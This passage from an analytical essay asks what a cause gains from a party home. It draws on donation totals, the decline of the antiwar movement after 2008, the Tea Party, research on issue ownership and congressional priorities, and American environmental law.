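Small donors are the other large source of money a party can reach. ActBlue, a nonprofit founded in 2004, processes donations for Democratic candidates and progressive organizations and can store donors' card details, so past donors can give again in seconds. This makes it easy for a cause the party has accepted to collect money, but much of what people give in response to a threat goes to candidates. When Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died in September 2020, putting the future of abortion rights in doubt, people gave about $91 million through ActBlue in 28 hours, much of it to Democrats running for the Senate. Many of those candidates lost,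 whereas donations to an abortion rights organization would at least have left it with staff or savings.

GiveGreen tries to combine the two by letting an environmental group choose the candidates. It raised just under $45 million for the 2020 elections and had passed $50 million by the end of September 2024. LCV's *GiveGreen Continues Record-Breaking Cycle, Raises Over $50 Million to Elect Climate Champions* (2024) presented this as a new record. Adjusted for inflation, the 2020 total was still higher, at about $54 million in 2024 dollars, but donors had five more weeks to give before the election.

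### The League of Conservation Voters' spending

Testing what party adoption added would require comparing environmental election spending today with that of the 1970s, when both parties had many environmentalists in Congress. Even with good figures, much of the comparison would be unreliable because the law has changed, and super PACs have existed only since 2010. LCV's recent totals can show only how a cause's election money develops when voters have associated the cause with one party for about two decades.

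The totals come from several places. The Society of Environmental Journalists (2016) summarized a Washington Post report on that year's campaign, and E&E News' *LCV eyes record spending in 2024 race* gives the later figures. The third column converts them to 2024 dollars with the consumer price index:

| Election | Spending | In 2024 dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | almost $15 million | $20 million | LCV's main nonprofit only |
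| 2016 | at least $40 million | $52 million | Announced a month before the election |
| 2020 | $115 million | $139 million | LCV's super PAC and affiliates, with $43 million in gifts to candidates |
| 2022 | $105 million | $113 million | Super PAC and affiliates, midterm election |
| 2024 | $120 million | $120 million | Super PAC and affiliates, as planned in spring |

Adjusted for inflation, spending rose by a factor of about 2.7 between 2016 and 2020. Planned spending for 2024 was a record in nominal dollars, but about 14% less than the 2020 total after inflation.

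Some of the growth up to 2020 may come from counting more kinds of money. If the 2016 figure left out supporters' gifts to candidates, the comparable total for 2020 is $72 million, or $87 million in 2024 dollars. Total spending on federal elections also rose, from about $6.5 billion in 2016 to $14.4 billion in 2020. If LCV's total had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about $89 million. At most $26 million, not adjusted for inflation, might therefore reflect a growing interest in the environment or in defeating President Trump.

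Public filings cover only part of these sums. ProPublica's *Lcv Victory Fund* shows that LCV's super PAC spent $81.7 million in the 2024 cycle. Affiliates and individual donors would have had to provide the rest of the planned $120 million, so LCV's totals are safer to treat as claims about a whole network than as audited accounts.

The money has also changed what LCV talks about. Maysmith wrote that the group's 2020 messages covered racial justice and the coronavirus as well as climate and pollution, and that its partners included the Democrats' main House and Senate super PACs. This may have been the best way to reach voters that year, but it meant that some of the $115 million paid for arguments the rest of the party was already making.

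Election money does not provide a steady income. Ballotpedia's *League of Conservation Voters* lists the nonprofit's revenue as $12 million in 2011, $41 million in 2012, $21 million in 2013 and $49 million in 2014. Revenue more than doubled in each election year. Some of the 2012 increase lasted, since revenue in 2013 was still well above its 2011 level.

### Giving after a defeat

Some causes have raised the most money just after their allies lost. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used to raise about $4 million a year online. On one weekend in January 2017, after President Trump barred travelers from seven mostly Muslim countries, about 350,000 people gave it $24 million. ACLU membership grew from 400,000 to 1.84 million in the fifteen months after the 2016 election.

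At Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and other reproductive health care, the increase began before the election. Its private contributions rose by a quarter, from about $354 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 2015 to $446 million in the next, when a Democrat was president and congressional Republicans were trying to cut off the organization's federal funding. Contributions reached $533 million in the fiscal year of Trump's victory and $631 million in the year after it.

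The ACLU kept more of its gains than Planned Parenthood did. Planned Parenthood's contributions fell to $510 million by fiscal year 2020, only about 6% more than in 2016 after inflation. By 2021 the ACLU's annual budget had roughly tripled to more than $300 million, and it employed about twice as many lawyers. A burst of small gifts had enabled it to keep suing the government, which was probably what the donors wanted.

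These gains probably should not count as benefits of a party home. The ACLU does not endorse candidates and sues administrations of both parties. Its donors seem to have responded to a threat to civil liberties that the election result made credible. Planned Parenthood's later fundraising supports this reading. It received nearly $1 billion in private contributions in the year after the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in June 2022, even though a Democrat was president.

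The donor networks show a similar pattern. The Democracy Alliance began after John Kerry lost the 2004 presidential election, and giving to its recommended groups nearly doubled in 2006, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Giving fell from $55.6 million in 2008 to $48.1 million in 2009, Obama's first year. The recession may explain part of that drop, but attendance at the Koch seminars grew during the same recession. But there are exceptions. The Alliance's recommended groups received the most, $75 million, in 2015, when Obama was president. The Kochs also founded their seminars while Republicans were in power, because they were frustrated with President Bush's spending, and attendance dipped after Republicans lost in 2012.

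The Democrats' defeat in 2024 did not clearly bring LCV more money either. Its super PAC pledged at least $50 million for the 2026 midterms, compared with just over $40 million in 2022, according to NOTUS's *LCV Victory Fund Will Spend at Least $50 Million Backing Democrats*. Inflation accounts for about half of the increase, and LCV described the sum as "on par" with earlier midterms. Donors may have been tired after three presidential campaigns against the same opponent, or less convinced that another large gift would help.

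When a cause's party wins, its organizations often have more to pay for. The Jersey Vindicator, using OpenSecrets data, reports that spending on federal environmental lobbying rose from $18.7 million in 2020 to $26.6 million in 2021, the year Democrats took over the presidency and the Senate, and kept rising afterwards. It had jumped by even more in 2014, from $14.4 million to $25.6 million, when the Obama administration was issuing new environmental rules, but it fell back the next year. A cause may therefore need more money for lobbying just after its party wins, when its donors see less reason to give.

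## Members, staff and allied groups

After their party wins, members may stop turning up, just as donors may give less. A group can take longer to notice the loss of members, because it can check its bank balance but rarely knows how many people would come if it called them.

A group can count its staff, local chapters and active members. Turnout at protests is the most visible measure, but it varies with the weather and the news. Access to the people who draft laws is harder to measure. Invitations to testify and meetings with committee staff are some evidence of it, and a bill that includes a passage from the group's draft is better evidence. These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a director may get more meetings in Congress while local chapters close.

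### Who marched against the wars

The American movement against the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq is an unusually well-measured case of members leaving the movement after their party won. By 2008 the Democrats had adopted its demand to end the war in Iraq, which their presidential nominee, Barack Obama, promised to do within 16 months of taking office. They had not adopted its demand to leave Afghanistan, where Obama planned to send more troops.

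Michael Heaney, a political scientist, and Fabio Rojas, a sociologist, collected 5,398 questionnaires from people at 27 antiwar protests between January 2007 and December 2009 for *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011). They also interviewed 40 leaders and observed planning meetings, lobby days and fundraisers, according to the University of Michigan's summary, *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011). They extended the work in a book, *Party in the Street* (Heaney and Rojas, 2015).

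The book's *Introduction* describes a rally in Washington on January 27, 2007, less than three months after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress. More than 100,000 people pressed the new majority to end the Iraq war. By October 2009, protests were drawing only hundreds. The share of Democrats among the protesters fell from about 50% to roughly 20% over the period, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Econlib (2011). More than half of that drop came after Obama took office, when the share fell from 37% in January 2009 to 19% in November. The share of third-party members rose from 16% to 34% in the same months.

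Heaney and Rojas attribute the decline to many protesters' loyalty to both the movement and the Democratic Party. Under President George W. Bush, Democrats who marched opposed both a war and a Republican president. Once Democrats governed, marching against the war meant opposing their own party. Loyalty to a party tends to be stronger and last longer than loyalty to a movement, so most of these protesters stayed with the party. They didn't have to change their minds about war to do so. Obama had promised to leave Iraq, his record was ambiguous enough for supporters to read favorably, and a Democratic majority could pass health care reform.

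The surveys support several steps of this account. Hostility to Republicans made Democrats more likely to attend protests. In passages of their book quoted in activist David Swanson's ZNetwork review, Heaney and Rojas report that Democrats were more likely than other protesters to reduce their participation, think Obama was managing the wars well, and turn to other issues. People who identified strongly with social movements were more likely to stay involved.

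In *What's Wrong With the U.S. Peace Movement*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2015) draws the harsher conclusion that the movement "was not about peace". That doesn't follow from the evidence, since a person can sincerely oppose a war and still care more about who governs.

### How much of the decline the party explains

The departure of Democrats accounts for less of the decline than the percentages may suggest. Suppose 100,000 people came to a rally in early 2007 and 1,000 to one in late 2009, and that Democrats made up half of the first crowd and a fifth of the second:

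| | Early 2007 | Late 2009 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50,000 | 200 | 99.6% |
| Everyone else | 50,000 | 800 | 98.4% |

Nearly all the other protesters left too. If Democrats had left only at the same rate as everyone else, the second rally would have drawn 1,600 people instead of 1,000. Heaney and Rojas could argue that the Democrats' departure drove others away by breaking up the broad coalition that organized the large marches. This is plausible, since few people travel across the country for a small rally, but the numbers would be similar if something else had discouraged all protesters.

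One possible explanation for the decline in antiwar protest is the course of the wars. About 1,000 American troops died in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2007 and about 470 in 2008, and late that year Bush's government agreed to leave Iraq by the end of 2011. Daniel Kuehn, who had protested against the invasion of Iraq, replied to Caplan that people like him had opposed going in, so they had no reason to march against a withdrawal. This explanation fits the decline of 2008 well but the next two years less well, because American deaths stayed at about the same level in 2009 and rose in 2010 as Obama sent more troops to Afghanistan. Bet On It's *Party in the Street and the Party in Their Heads* quotes Heaney and Rojas as finding "more continuity than change" between the two presidents' war policies.

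Kuehn, however, had never opposed the war in Afghanistan. Todd Gitlin, a scholar of social movements, made a related point in the Los Angeles Times' *Antiwar movement fighting burnout and awkwardness*, which described that war as morally ambiguous to some Americans. Heaney and Rojas argue that if party loyalty had not mattered, Democrats and other protesters would have behaved alike. But even without party loyalty, the end of the Iraq war would have sent more Democrats home if they had opposed mainly that war while third-party radicals opposed both. The best test would be to follow protesters who opposed the Afghan war under Bush and see how many of the Democrats among them marched against it under Obama.

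The recession hurt all protesters' finances, so it can hardly explain why Democrats left faster. It also began in December 2007, months after the rallies had started to shrink. Feuds between organizers are a weak explanation too. In *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement* (2008), Heaney and Rojas found that when the two main antiwar coalitions stopped working together, the change of leadership made little difference to the makeup of the crowds.

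British marches against the Iraq war also shrank, although Labour governed throughout. Police estimated that about 750,000 people joined the London march of February 2003, and later marches were far smaller. Large antiwar protests therefore tend to shrink even when the governing party stays the same, often because the war they tried to prevent has begun. The London march also shows that huge numbers will march against a government of the left, though some of the marchers may have been Conservatives or Liberal Democrats with no loyalty to Labour.

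Party loyalty probably sped up the decline of the American antiwar movement and made it harder to reverse in 2009. Heaney and Rojas also cite burnout, lack of money and frustration as causes.

### What happened to the coalitions

United for Peace and Justice, the coalition behind the January 2007 rally, lost much of its funding and then its staff. Its coordinator, Leslie Cagan, said in early 2009 that fundraising had fallen by as much as 50% because Obama was president, according to Polizeros' *Lean times for the anti-war movement* (2009). In a letter to member groups, *United for Peace & Justice Revamps Operations Into Network* (2010), the steering committee instead blamed the economic crisis, which it said had drawn attention away from peace. Faced with lower income and a large debt, the committee had switched to volunteers, and it voted 14 to 5 to turn the coalition into a looser network.

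The coalition never recovered. ProPublica's *United For Peace And Justice Inc* lists revenue of $36,641 for the year that ended in January 2012 and no more than $63,932 in any of the next eight years. That peak came in Donald Trump's first year as president and would barely have paid one organizer. The coalition's staff and local contacts had dispersed, and the return of a Republican president did not rebuild it, though there was also no new war on the scale of Iraq.

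Antiwar donations began shifting to Obama's campaign before the Democrats won the presidency. The Nation's *The Defunding of the Peace Movement* describes a plan by wealthy donors and progressive groups to spend tens of millions of dollars on an antiwar message during the 2008 campaign. They had already spent $12 million in Republican districts in 2007. The plan collapsed after Obama, running as an antiwar candidate, attracted donations that might otherwise have built antiwar organizations and his campaign discouraged independent spending. Cagan said that $100,000 would have let her put organizers in key states.

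Yet support in Congress grew as the movement shrank. *Why is the U.S. anti-war movement losing support?* (Phillip, 2010) reports that 102 House Democrats voted against emergency war funding in July 2010, up from 32 the year before. Activists attributed the change to falling public support for the Afghan war. The peace activist David Cortright recalls that a White House official phoned him in December 2011, as the last troops left Iraq, to thank the movement for making the withdrawal possible. The official may have been right, but thanks given after the decision do not show that the movement had a say in it.

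### The Tea Party's local groups

The Tea Party, a conservative movement against Obama's policies, grew during the same recession that antiwar organizers blamed for their troubles. For *The Tea Party and the Remaking of Republican Conservatism* (2012), Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson visited groups and interviewed members in several states. They counted roughly 1,000 local groups, with perhaps 200,000 active participants. Volunteers ran most of the groups. National organizations with wealthy backers supplied training and speakers, and conservative media, especially Fox News, told people where to gather.

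The Tea Party was closer to its party than the antiwar movement was to its own. Heaney and Rojas measured how often newspaper articles associated each movement with a party. According to a passage in Econlib (2015), the antiwar movement matched the Tea Party's level, about 60%, after a little over a year, but averaged only about 28% in its second through fourth years. The Tea Party was never as large as the antiwar movement at its height but was more successful, according to a review in Good Authority, which concludes that closeness to a party can help a movement succeed as well as cause it to fail. The review adds that a movement for lower taxes could easily find rich donors.

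The Republican Party's support probably did not cause this growth. The groups formed in 2009 and 2010, when Republicans had lost the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and most of their members were already Republican voters. These members had a president to oppose, as antiwar Democrats had under Bush. The Tea Party's rise therefore fits Heaney and Rojas's theory, but it does not show that a party home builds local groups.

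In November 2010 Republicans gained 63 House seats and won the chamber. Many local Tea Party groups then closed, and Skocpol estimated in 2012 that about 600 were left. That was a loss of 40% in two years, though the antiwar movement lost far more. One reason may be that Obama was still president, so the Tea Party's side had won only part of the government. Some members had also taken positions in local Republican committees, where a count of Tea Party groups would miss them. The remaining activists could still help defeat a party leader in 2014, when a little-known professor they supported beat Eric Cantor, the House majority leader, in his primary.

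A closer parallel to 2009 came in 2017, when Republicans held the presidency and Congress. The federal deficit grew from $665 billion that year to $984 billion in 2019, during an economic expansion, but nothing like the Tea Party protests of 2009 followed. This looks like the antiwar movement's silence over Afghanistan, but as in Kuehn's case, we can't call it desertion without knowing what the members themselves wanted. Skocpol and Williamson had found that Tea Party members supported Social Security and Medicare and mainly resented spending on people they considered undeserving, including unauthorized immigrants. Trump may have given many of them what they already wanted.

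### A hearing for the cause's drafts

Policy organizations can benefit from an alliance with a party even when fewer people march. In *Partisan Policy Networks* (2025), the political scientist Zachary Albert examines how research organizations became allies of one party and advocates for its policies. The party's legislators consider an aligned organization's drafts because they need proposals and trust those who share their aims.

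Legislators depend on outside groups for technical help partly because Congress has cut its own sources of expertise. In 1995 the new Republican majority cut House committee staff by about a third, and Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technical questions since the early 1970s. An organization that can draft a workable bill on a technical subject therefore offers something scarce. Drafting such a bill may take only a handful of specialists, so gaining that ability is more realistic for a small movement than gaining a thousand local groups.

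The disadvantage of aligning with one party is that the other stops listening. The majority party chooses most of the witnesses at congressional hearings, so an aligned organization may get fewer invitations to testify when its party loses the majority. After one election, it can go from drafting bills to criticizing them. Its staff may find jobs in its own party's next administration but not in the other party's.

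In 1989 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organization, proposed requiring households to have health insurance. When Democrats put such a requirement into their 2010 health law, Heritage opposed the law and told a federal court that it had changed its position. The change may have been sincere, but an organization so closely aligned with the Republicans could hardly have helped Democrats pass the requirement even if it had still supported the idea.

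A cause can reduce this risk by keeping two separate organizations, one that works closely with the party and another that briefs both parties. The second needs its own staff and donors, or legislators in the other party will realize it isn't independent. AI pause organizations would need some Republican votes, so a second organization might be worth the extra cost.

### Signs of drift

An organizer can look for partisan drift in a group's choice of targets. Swanson writes that well before 2008, MoveOn, a large progressive group, held antiwar events in the districts of prowar Republicans but not in those of prowar Democrats. A group can check for this by listing the legislators who voted against its demand, then comparing each party's share of that list with the share of protests aimed at that party. Some imbalance is reasonable if one party has more legislators who might change their vote.

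Another sign is that a group's leaders stop asking members questions whose answers would embarrass the party. In March 2007 House Democratic leaders backed a bill that funded the war with conditions, while Representative Barbara Lee wanted to fund only a withdrawal. MoveOn asked its members to choose between the leaders' bill and nothing. According to Swanson, MoveOn's director admitted that the group had left out Lee's plan because members would have preferred it.

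The timing of a group's actions can also show that it is drifting from its cause. Heaney and Rojas note that antiwar leaders stopped sponsoring lobby days just when the new Democratic majority might have listened. Swanson remembers people on conference calls saying in 2008 that everyone was too busy with the election, and in 2009 that it was too early to protest against Obama. Either could have been true, but a group can guard against endless postponement by deciding before an election what it expects from its allies and on what date it will protest if they haven't acted.

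The way activists talk about politicians is a less reliable sign, but it is easy to observe. MRZine reported that at United for Peace and Justice's convention in December 2008, one speaker urged the movement to "provide the blocking that Barack needs" against entrenched interests, and several attendees looked forward to better "access". Other delegates objected to this view of the new administration. It would have been useful to track those delegates' attendance separately in later years, because a movement that keeps its critics still has people who will march against an ally.

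The most direct method is for a group to survey the same members before and after an election. It can ask which party they support and whether they would attend a protest against one of that party's leaders, then record who comes when it holds one. At a San Francisco march in March 2009, a member of a local Democratic club told the San Francisco Bay Guardian that many more people would have been there if the Republican John McCain had won. A group with records from before the election could have phoned the people who stayed home and asked why.

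## Time in the legislature, and laws

A cause might accept losing some marchers and donors if its party passed the law it wanted. To do that, the party has to give the issue time once it governs. Even then, it may still fail to get a bill through Congress, or may pass one that leaves out the cause's demand.

### Whether parties in power favor their own issues

Egan's *Partisan Priorities* (2013) examines what voters can infer from a party's reputation about how it will govern. He measured ownership with thousands of national poll questions, asked over four decades, about which party could better handle an issue, and estimated each party's advantage by decade. By this measure, most issues still have the same owner as in the 1970s. Green and Jennings found more change with their rankings, perhaps because decade averages smooth out shorter shifts.

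Egan applies issue ownership only to what he calls "consensus issues", meaning valence issues that both liberals and conservatives think the federal government should pursue. These include health care, lower taxes, clean air and safe streets. In all 27 General Social Surveys that included the question between 1973 and 2010, a majority said the country spent too little on improving health. Abortion and guns don't qualify, because no position on them improves a party's image with everyone. Republicans could therefore adopt the antiabortion cause without owning abortion in Egan's sense.

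He tests three explanations for why voters come to trust one party more on a consensus issue. They might like its policies, but Egan finds that they often don't. Over several decades, the typical voter was more likely to agree with Republicans about jobs and with Democrats about foreign policy, although each party had the better reputation on the other subject. The party might also get better results. Egan finds no detectable improvement in national conditions on a party's owned issues while it governs, and most people pay too little attention to such conditions to give credit for them. (Stiers and Dassonneville did find that falling unemployment improves a governing party's reputation, but unemployment is unusually visible.)

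Egan (2013), in *How Issue Ownership Distorts American Politics*, tests explanations for issue ownership and finds that only the parties' priorities explain it. Each party's members, from leaders to ordinary supporters, name the issues it owns as more important. In government, the parties also devote more major legislation and federal spending to the issues they own. When voters say a party handles an issue better, they are mostly recognizing its effort.

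This is more encouraging for advocates who want attention for their cause than for those who want results. Conditions such as crime or air quality change slowly and for many reasons, so a party's laws may have done some good that did not show up in national figures. Still, advocates should look for evidence that a law works before counting it as a gain.

Taxes are Egan's clearest example of effort. Republicans led the large tax cuts of 1981, 1986, 2001 and 2003. After President George H. W. Bush agreed to a tax increase in 1990 and lost the next election, no Republican in Congress voted for a broad-based increase through 2012. But the party that owns an issue can get credit for a law that the other party helped to write. Egan writes that nearly all the major federal expansions of health coverage came under Democrats, and his list includes laws of 1996 and 1997, which Clinton signed when Republicans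 controlled both chambers of Congress. Similarly, Democrats controlled the House when the tax cuts of 1981 and 1986 passed.

In *Party Reputations and Policy Priorities*, Green and Jennings (2017) quantified the link between reputation and attention. They used about 8,000 poll results from the United States and Britain to rank up to eleven issues by how competent the public thought the governing party was on each. Then they measured how much attention each issue received in the following election cycle. For the United States they used the president's State of the Union address and major laws from 1947 to 2012. For Britain they used acts of Parliament and the Queen's Speech, in which the government announces its plans for the session, from 1950 to 2010. They weighted American laws by their coverage in the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*, so that renaming a post office would count less than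 the Clean Air Act.

If a president's party controlled the House but had no popular support, an issue that nobody considered important would receive an estimated 5.4 percentage points more of the State of the Union address for each place it rose in the ranking. That effect is far too large for an ordinary year, because it would give the best of eleven issues 54 points more of the speech than the worst, when the eleven can average only about 9% each. The effect shrinks as the party becomes more popular and disappears at about 50% support. If it shrinks in a straight line, then at 45% support one place is worth about half a point, and the best issue receives about five points more than the worst.

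For laws, one place corresponded to 6.4 points in a slightly different model, a figure that should be read with the same caution. The result was also less reliable, because it appeared only after Green and Jennings accounted for popularity and other conditions. The effect on the address appeared in every version they tried. A president needs many other people's agreement to pass a law, though not to choose what to talk about.

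When about a quarter of respondents called an issue the country's most important problem, a party's reputation on it no longer made a significant difference to the laws Congress passed, presumably because any government would have to act. Reputation therefore matters most when few voters are demanding action on the issue. This fits Schlozman's claim that a party keeps working on an anchoring group's demand after public attention has moved on. Divided government seemed to weaken the effect of reputation on the president's address too, but that estimate just missed statistical significance.

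Epp, Lovett and Baumgartner, however, found no evidence in *Searching for Election Effects in US Policymaking and Spending* that leaders favor their party's issues in hearings, laws or the State of the Union address. They may disagree with Green and Jennings because of how each team measures issue ownership. Epp and colleagues rely on earlier studies to assign each issue to a party, while Green and Jennings update their rankings with new polls, which can show when a party's reputation has changed. Even so, the effect is unlikely to be large in most years if researchers who study the same speeches disagree about whether it exists.

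### The limits of the budget

Spending is a stricter test than speeches, because a dollar spent on one program can't be spent on another. *Finding the Limits of Partisan Budgeting* (Epp, Lovett and Baumgartner, 2013) divides the American budget from 1947 to 2009 into 67 categories. It assigns health, education and social programs to the Democrats, assigns defense and law enforcement to the Republicans, and treats the rest as neutral.

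They compared each category's growth with that of the whole budget. If total spending rises by 5% and a program by only 3%, the program has lost ground by two points. A change counts as consistent with the president's party if one of the party's own categories gains ground or one of the rival's loses it, and as inconsistent if the opposite happens. Over the whole period, 24.0% of changes were consistent and 24.8% were inconsistent. The result depended somewhat on who controlled Congress:

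| Control of government | Changes counted | Consistent with the president's party | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 2,306 | 22.5% | 26.1% |
| Unified | 1,501 | 26.4% | 22.9% |
| Unified, with enough senators to end a filibuster | 606 | 29.7% | 21.1% |

(The third row is part of the second. The remaining changes were in neutral categories.)

Presidents had slightly more success when their party also controlled Congress. Even when the party had enough senators to end a filibuster, about a fifth of the changes went against its priorities. This is partly because programs such as Social Security pay everyone who qualifies, so their cost rises as the population ages, whichever party governs. Wars and recessions also force parties to spend on things they did not campaign on.

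President Reagan's defense budget shows how easy it is to overestimate a party's influence. Epp, Lovett and Baumgartner (2014) note that defense spending grew by about $100 billion, or 20%, in his first term. But the increase had begun under his Democratic predecessor, Jimmy Carter, and Reagan's second term brought relatively large cuts.

The method records whether spending rose or fell but not by how much, so a tiny change in a small program counts as much as a huge increase in war spending. Egan could therefore be right that parties spend more on their owned issues, even though these results show that consistent changes are no more common than inconsistent ones. Still, a cause can't assume that its budget will grow when its party wins.

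Environmental programs may be an exception. Epp and colleagues also examined 24 other wealthy countries, mostly between 1990 and 2010, and found that the party effect was strongest on environmental spending, where 51% of changes were consistent with the governing party and 39% were not. On public order, which they assigned to the right, the figures were 39% and 51%. One likely reason is that environmental budgets are small and few people have a legal claim to payments from them, so a government can easily raise or cut these budgets. Pollution control made up only about 0.2% of American federal spending in 2008.

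A ban takes less money to carry out than a benefit, but it still needs inspectors. If a cause's party passes a ban and then loses an election, the next government may be able to weaken enforcement without repealing the law.

### How many priorities become law

When leaders do commit themselves to a bill, its chances are about even. For their book *The Limits of Party*, James Curry and Frances Lee followed what congressional majorities set out to do and what became of it. Curry and Lee (2022), in *One Obstacle among Many*, extend the data through 2020. They identified 284 priorities from the low bill numbers that leaders reserve for themselves and from the speeches that leaders give when a new Congress opens. Using press coverage, they then judged whether the majority got most of what it wanted, some of it, or no law at all:

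| Outcome for the majority party | Unified government (69 priorities) | Divided government (215 priorities) |
|---|---|---|
| Law with most of what it wanted | 35% | 15% |
| Law with some of what it wanted | 22% | 34% |
| No law | 43% | 51% |

The difference in outright failure is small enough to be due to chance. The main advantage of unified government is that the majority is more than twice as likely to get most of what it wanted. When a majority passes a law under divided government, it usually gets only part of what it wanted.

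These odds apply to demands that leaders have already made a priority. A bill with only a few sponsors would do much worse. Even a reserved number does not guarantee that a bill will get out of committee. In 2005 Republican leaders reserved the first bill number in each chamber for President George W. Bush's plan to add private accounts to Social Security, the public pension system. No committee ever reported a bill, although the party controlled both chambers and the president toured the country to promote it.

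An essay published by the Social Science Research Council applied a similar method to the House over a longer period, 1957 to 2016. On average, leaders had about fifteen priorities in each two-year Congress and enacted just over 40% of them. Greater party unity does not seem to have helped. According to Political Science Now's *Non-Party Government*, recent majorities have failed somewhat more often than the less united majorities of the 1980s and 1990s.

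The filibuster explains fewer of the failures under unified government than party leaders tend to claim. Curry and Lee attribute a third of them to the 60-vote rule, including bills that leaders dropped because they expected a filibuster. If all those bills had passed, the failure rate would have fallen from 43% to about 29%. The other failures happened because members of the majority party disagreed with each other. In 23% of cases one chamber passed a bill and the other did not, for reasons other than a filibuster, and in another 23% neither chamber took any formal action. Leaders seldom publicize these disagreements and have an incentive to blame the other party, so the public hears much more about filibusters.

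Curry and Lee go too far when they say that internal disagreement was also the more common cause of failure under divided government. By their own figures, the opposition caused 57% of those failures, and it could use the presidency, the other chamber or the filibuster. Across all cases, internal disagreement accounts for about half of the failures, which still makes it a more common cause than the filibuster alone.

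A cause has to win over more than its party's leaders. A few of the party's legislators whose districts a bill would hurt can stop it, especially when the majority is small. That happened to labor's card-recognition bill in 2009, when several Democratic senators opposed it.

### What is left of the demand

Most successful bills also need support from the other party. In *Unified or divided government?*, Curry and Lee (2020) found that majorities passed laws over the minority's clear opposition on only 19 of 265 priorities between 1985 and 2018. In an earlier, stricter count summarized by the University of Maryland, only 10 of 254 priorities were clear successes achieved without support from members of the minority and its top leaders.

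Majorities most often succeeded by backing down. They began with a partisan proposal and dropped its most controversial parts until enough of the opposition accepted the rest. This happened in 60% of successes under divided government and 38% under unified government. Other majorities chose a popular proposal from the start, or traded one party's priority for the other's. In 2007 Democrats got the first minimum wage increase in ten years by accepting tax breaks for small businesses. Labor gained without giving up any of its own demand, because the concession was on a different issue.

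Leaders can also attach a measure to a spending bill that Congress has to pass. In 2019 they did this to fund research on gun violence and raise the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. Few of that year's additions would probably have passed on their own.

Curry and Lee conclude that a party's best chance is usually to build a broad coalition. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that bills that pass tend to have bipartisan support because the rules require it, not that a party seeking such support for a particular bill would find it. Some demands also survive compromise better than others. A smaller rise in the minimum wage can still help workers, but if a movement wants a dangerous activity to stop completely, a law that permits a little of it may be worth almost nothing.

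A party home might also protect the demand by keeping legislators committed to it when public opinion changes. Egan finds that lawmakers respond significantly less to shifts in opinion on the issues their party owns, both in making policy and in distributing spending. He attributes this to party activists, who are especially inflexible on those issues. *Partisan Priorities* describes this as a distortion of democracy, because parties work on problems the public cares about but make policies further to the left or right than the public wants.

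This may be an advantage for a cause. If public support for its demand fell after a few years without an accident, the party would be less likely to drop the demand. But the same inflexibility could hurt a newcomer if the party's older groups already have a settled position on the issue. A shift in public opinion toward the newcomer's demand would then have less effect on the party's legislators than on those in other parties.

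*Issue Ownership and Representation* uses a formal model to examine why voters let politicians ignore them. The model supports two explanations, that voters share the party's aims on the issue or that they consider the party more competent to handle it. It gives little support for the idea that legislators escape punishment because their party's positions are especially consistent. Since Egan found that parties perform no better on the issues they own, voters' belief in a party's competence may rest on its visible effort. A party could then keep their trust by working hard on an issue even if its laws did little to solve the problem.

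### Environmental law before and after the parties divided

American environmental law lets us compare a cause's record in Congress before and after it had a party home. In *Red, Green, and Blue* (2019), Karol describes how environmental protection once had supporters in both parties and later divided them. Environmental groups grew closer to the Democrats, while industries that stood to lose from regulation worked with Republicans. Politicians divided on the issue before most voters did.

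The table lists some of the main laws and the most important failure. For laws that presidents vetoed, it gives the votes to override:

| Year | Law or bill | President | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Clean Air Act amendments | Nixon (R) | 1 vote against | 73–0 |
| 1972 | Clean Water Act | Nixon (R), vetoed | 247–23 | 52–12 |
| 1973 | Endangered Species Act | Nixon (R) | 355–4 | 92–0 |
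| 1980 | Superfund, to clean up toxic waste | Carter (D) | 274–94 | 78–9 |
| 1987 | Clean Water Act amendments | Reagan (R), vetoed | 401–26 | 86–14 |
| 1990 | Clean Air Act amendments | George H. W. Bush (R) | 401–25 | 89–10 |
| 1996 | Drinking water amendments | Clinton (D) | 392–30 | 98–0 |
| 2009 | Limits on greenhouse gases | Obama (D) | 219–212 | No vote |
| 2016 | Stricter review of toxic chemicals | Obama (D) | 403–12 | Voice vote |
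| 2020 | Reduction of hydrofluorocarbons | Trump (R) | In a spending bill | In a spending bill |

Democrats controlled both chambers when Congress passed the six laws up to 1990, but Republicans held the presidency for five of them. At first the parties competed for the issue, so environmentalists could gain from both. In 1970 President Richard Nixon wanted credit for cleaning up the air, and so did Senator Edmund Muskie, a Democrat who seemed likely to run against him in 1972. Nixon proposed a bill, and Muskie's committee wrote a stricter one, which Nixon signed. It ordered carmakers to cut their main pollutants by about 90% within roughly five years.

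These laws were demanding, but their supporters did not get everything they wanted. Carmakers said they couldn't meet the deadlines, and the government postponed them several times. The 1990 law required large cuts in the pollution that causes acid rain, but it let power companies trade permits to pollute. Many environmentalists disliked permit trading, although the Environmental Defense Fund had promoted it. Curry and Lee count the 1990 law among the major successes of divided government.

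It is less clear which party owned the environment in those years. Egan's estimates suggest that most issues already had their present owners in the 1970s, and he assigns the environment to the Democrats. In Green and Jennings's ranking, it became the Democrats' best issue only in the 1992–1996 cycle. If Democrats already had the better reputation in the 1970s, Republicans voted for environmental laws despite it. The later division probably resulted more from the alliances Karol describes than from what voters told pollsters. A cause might therefore keep votes in both parties even if one becomes known for its issue, provided no powerful group in the other party opposes its demand.

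After 1990, the largest new demand was to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Democrats tried twice to make energy from fossil fuels more expensive, both times while they controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress. In 1993, the House passed President Clinton's proposed energy tax as part of a budget bill, but Democratic senators from energy-producing states helped force him to drop it. A 2009 bill would have set a declining limit on emissions and let companies trade permits.

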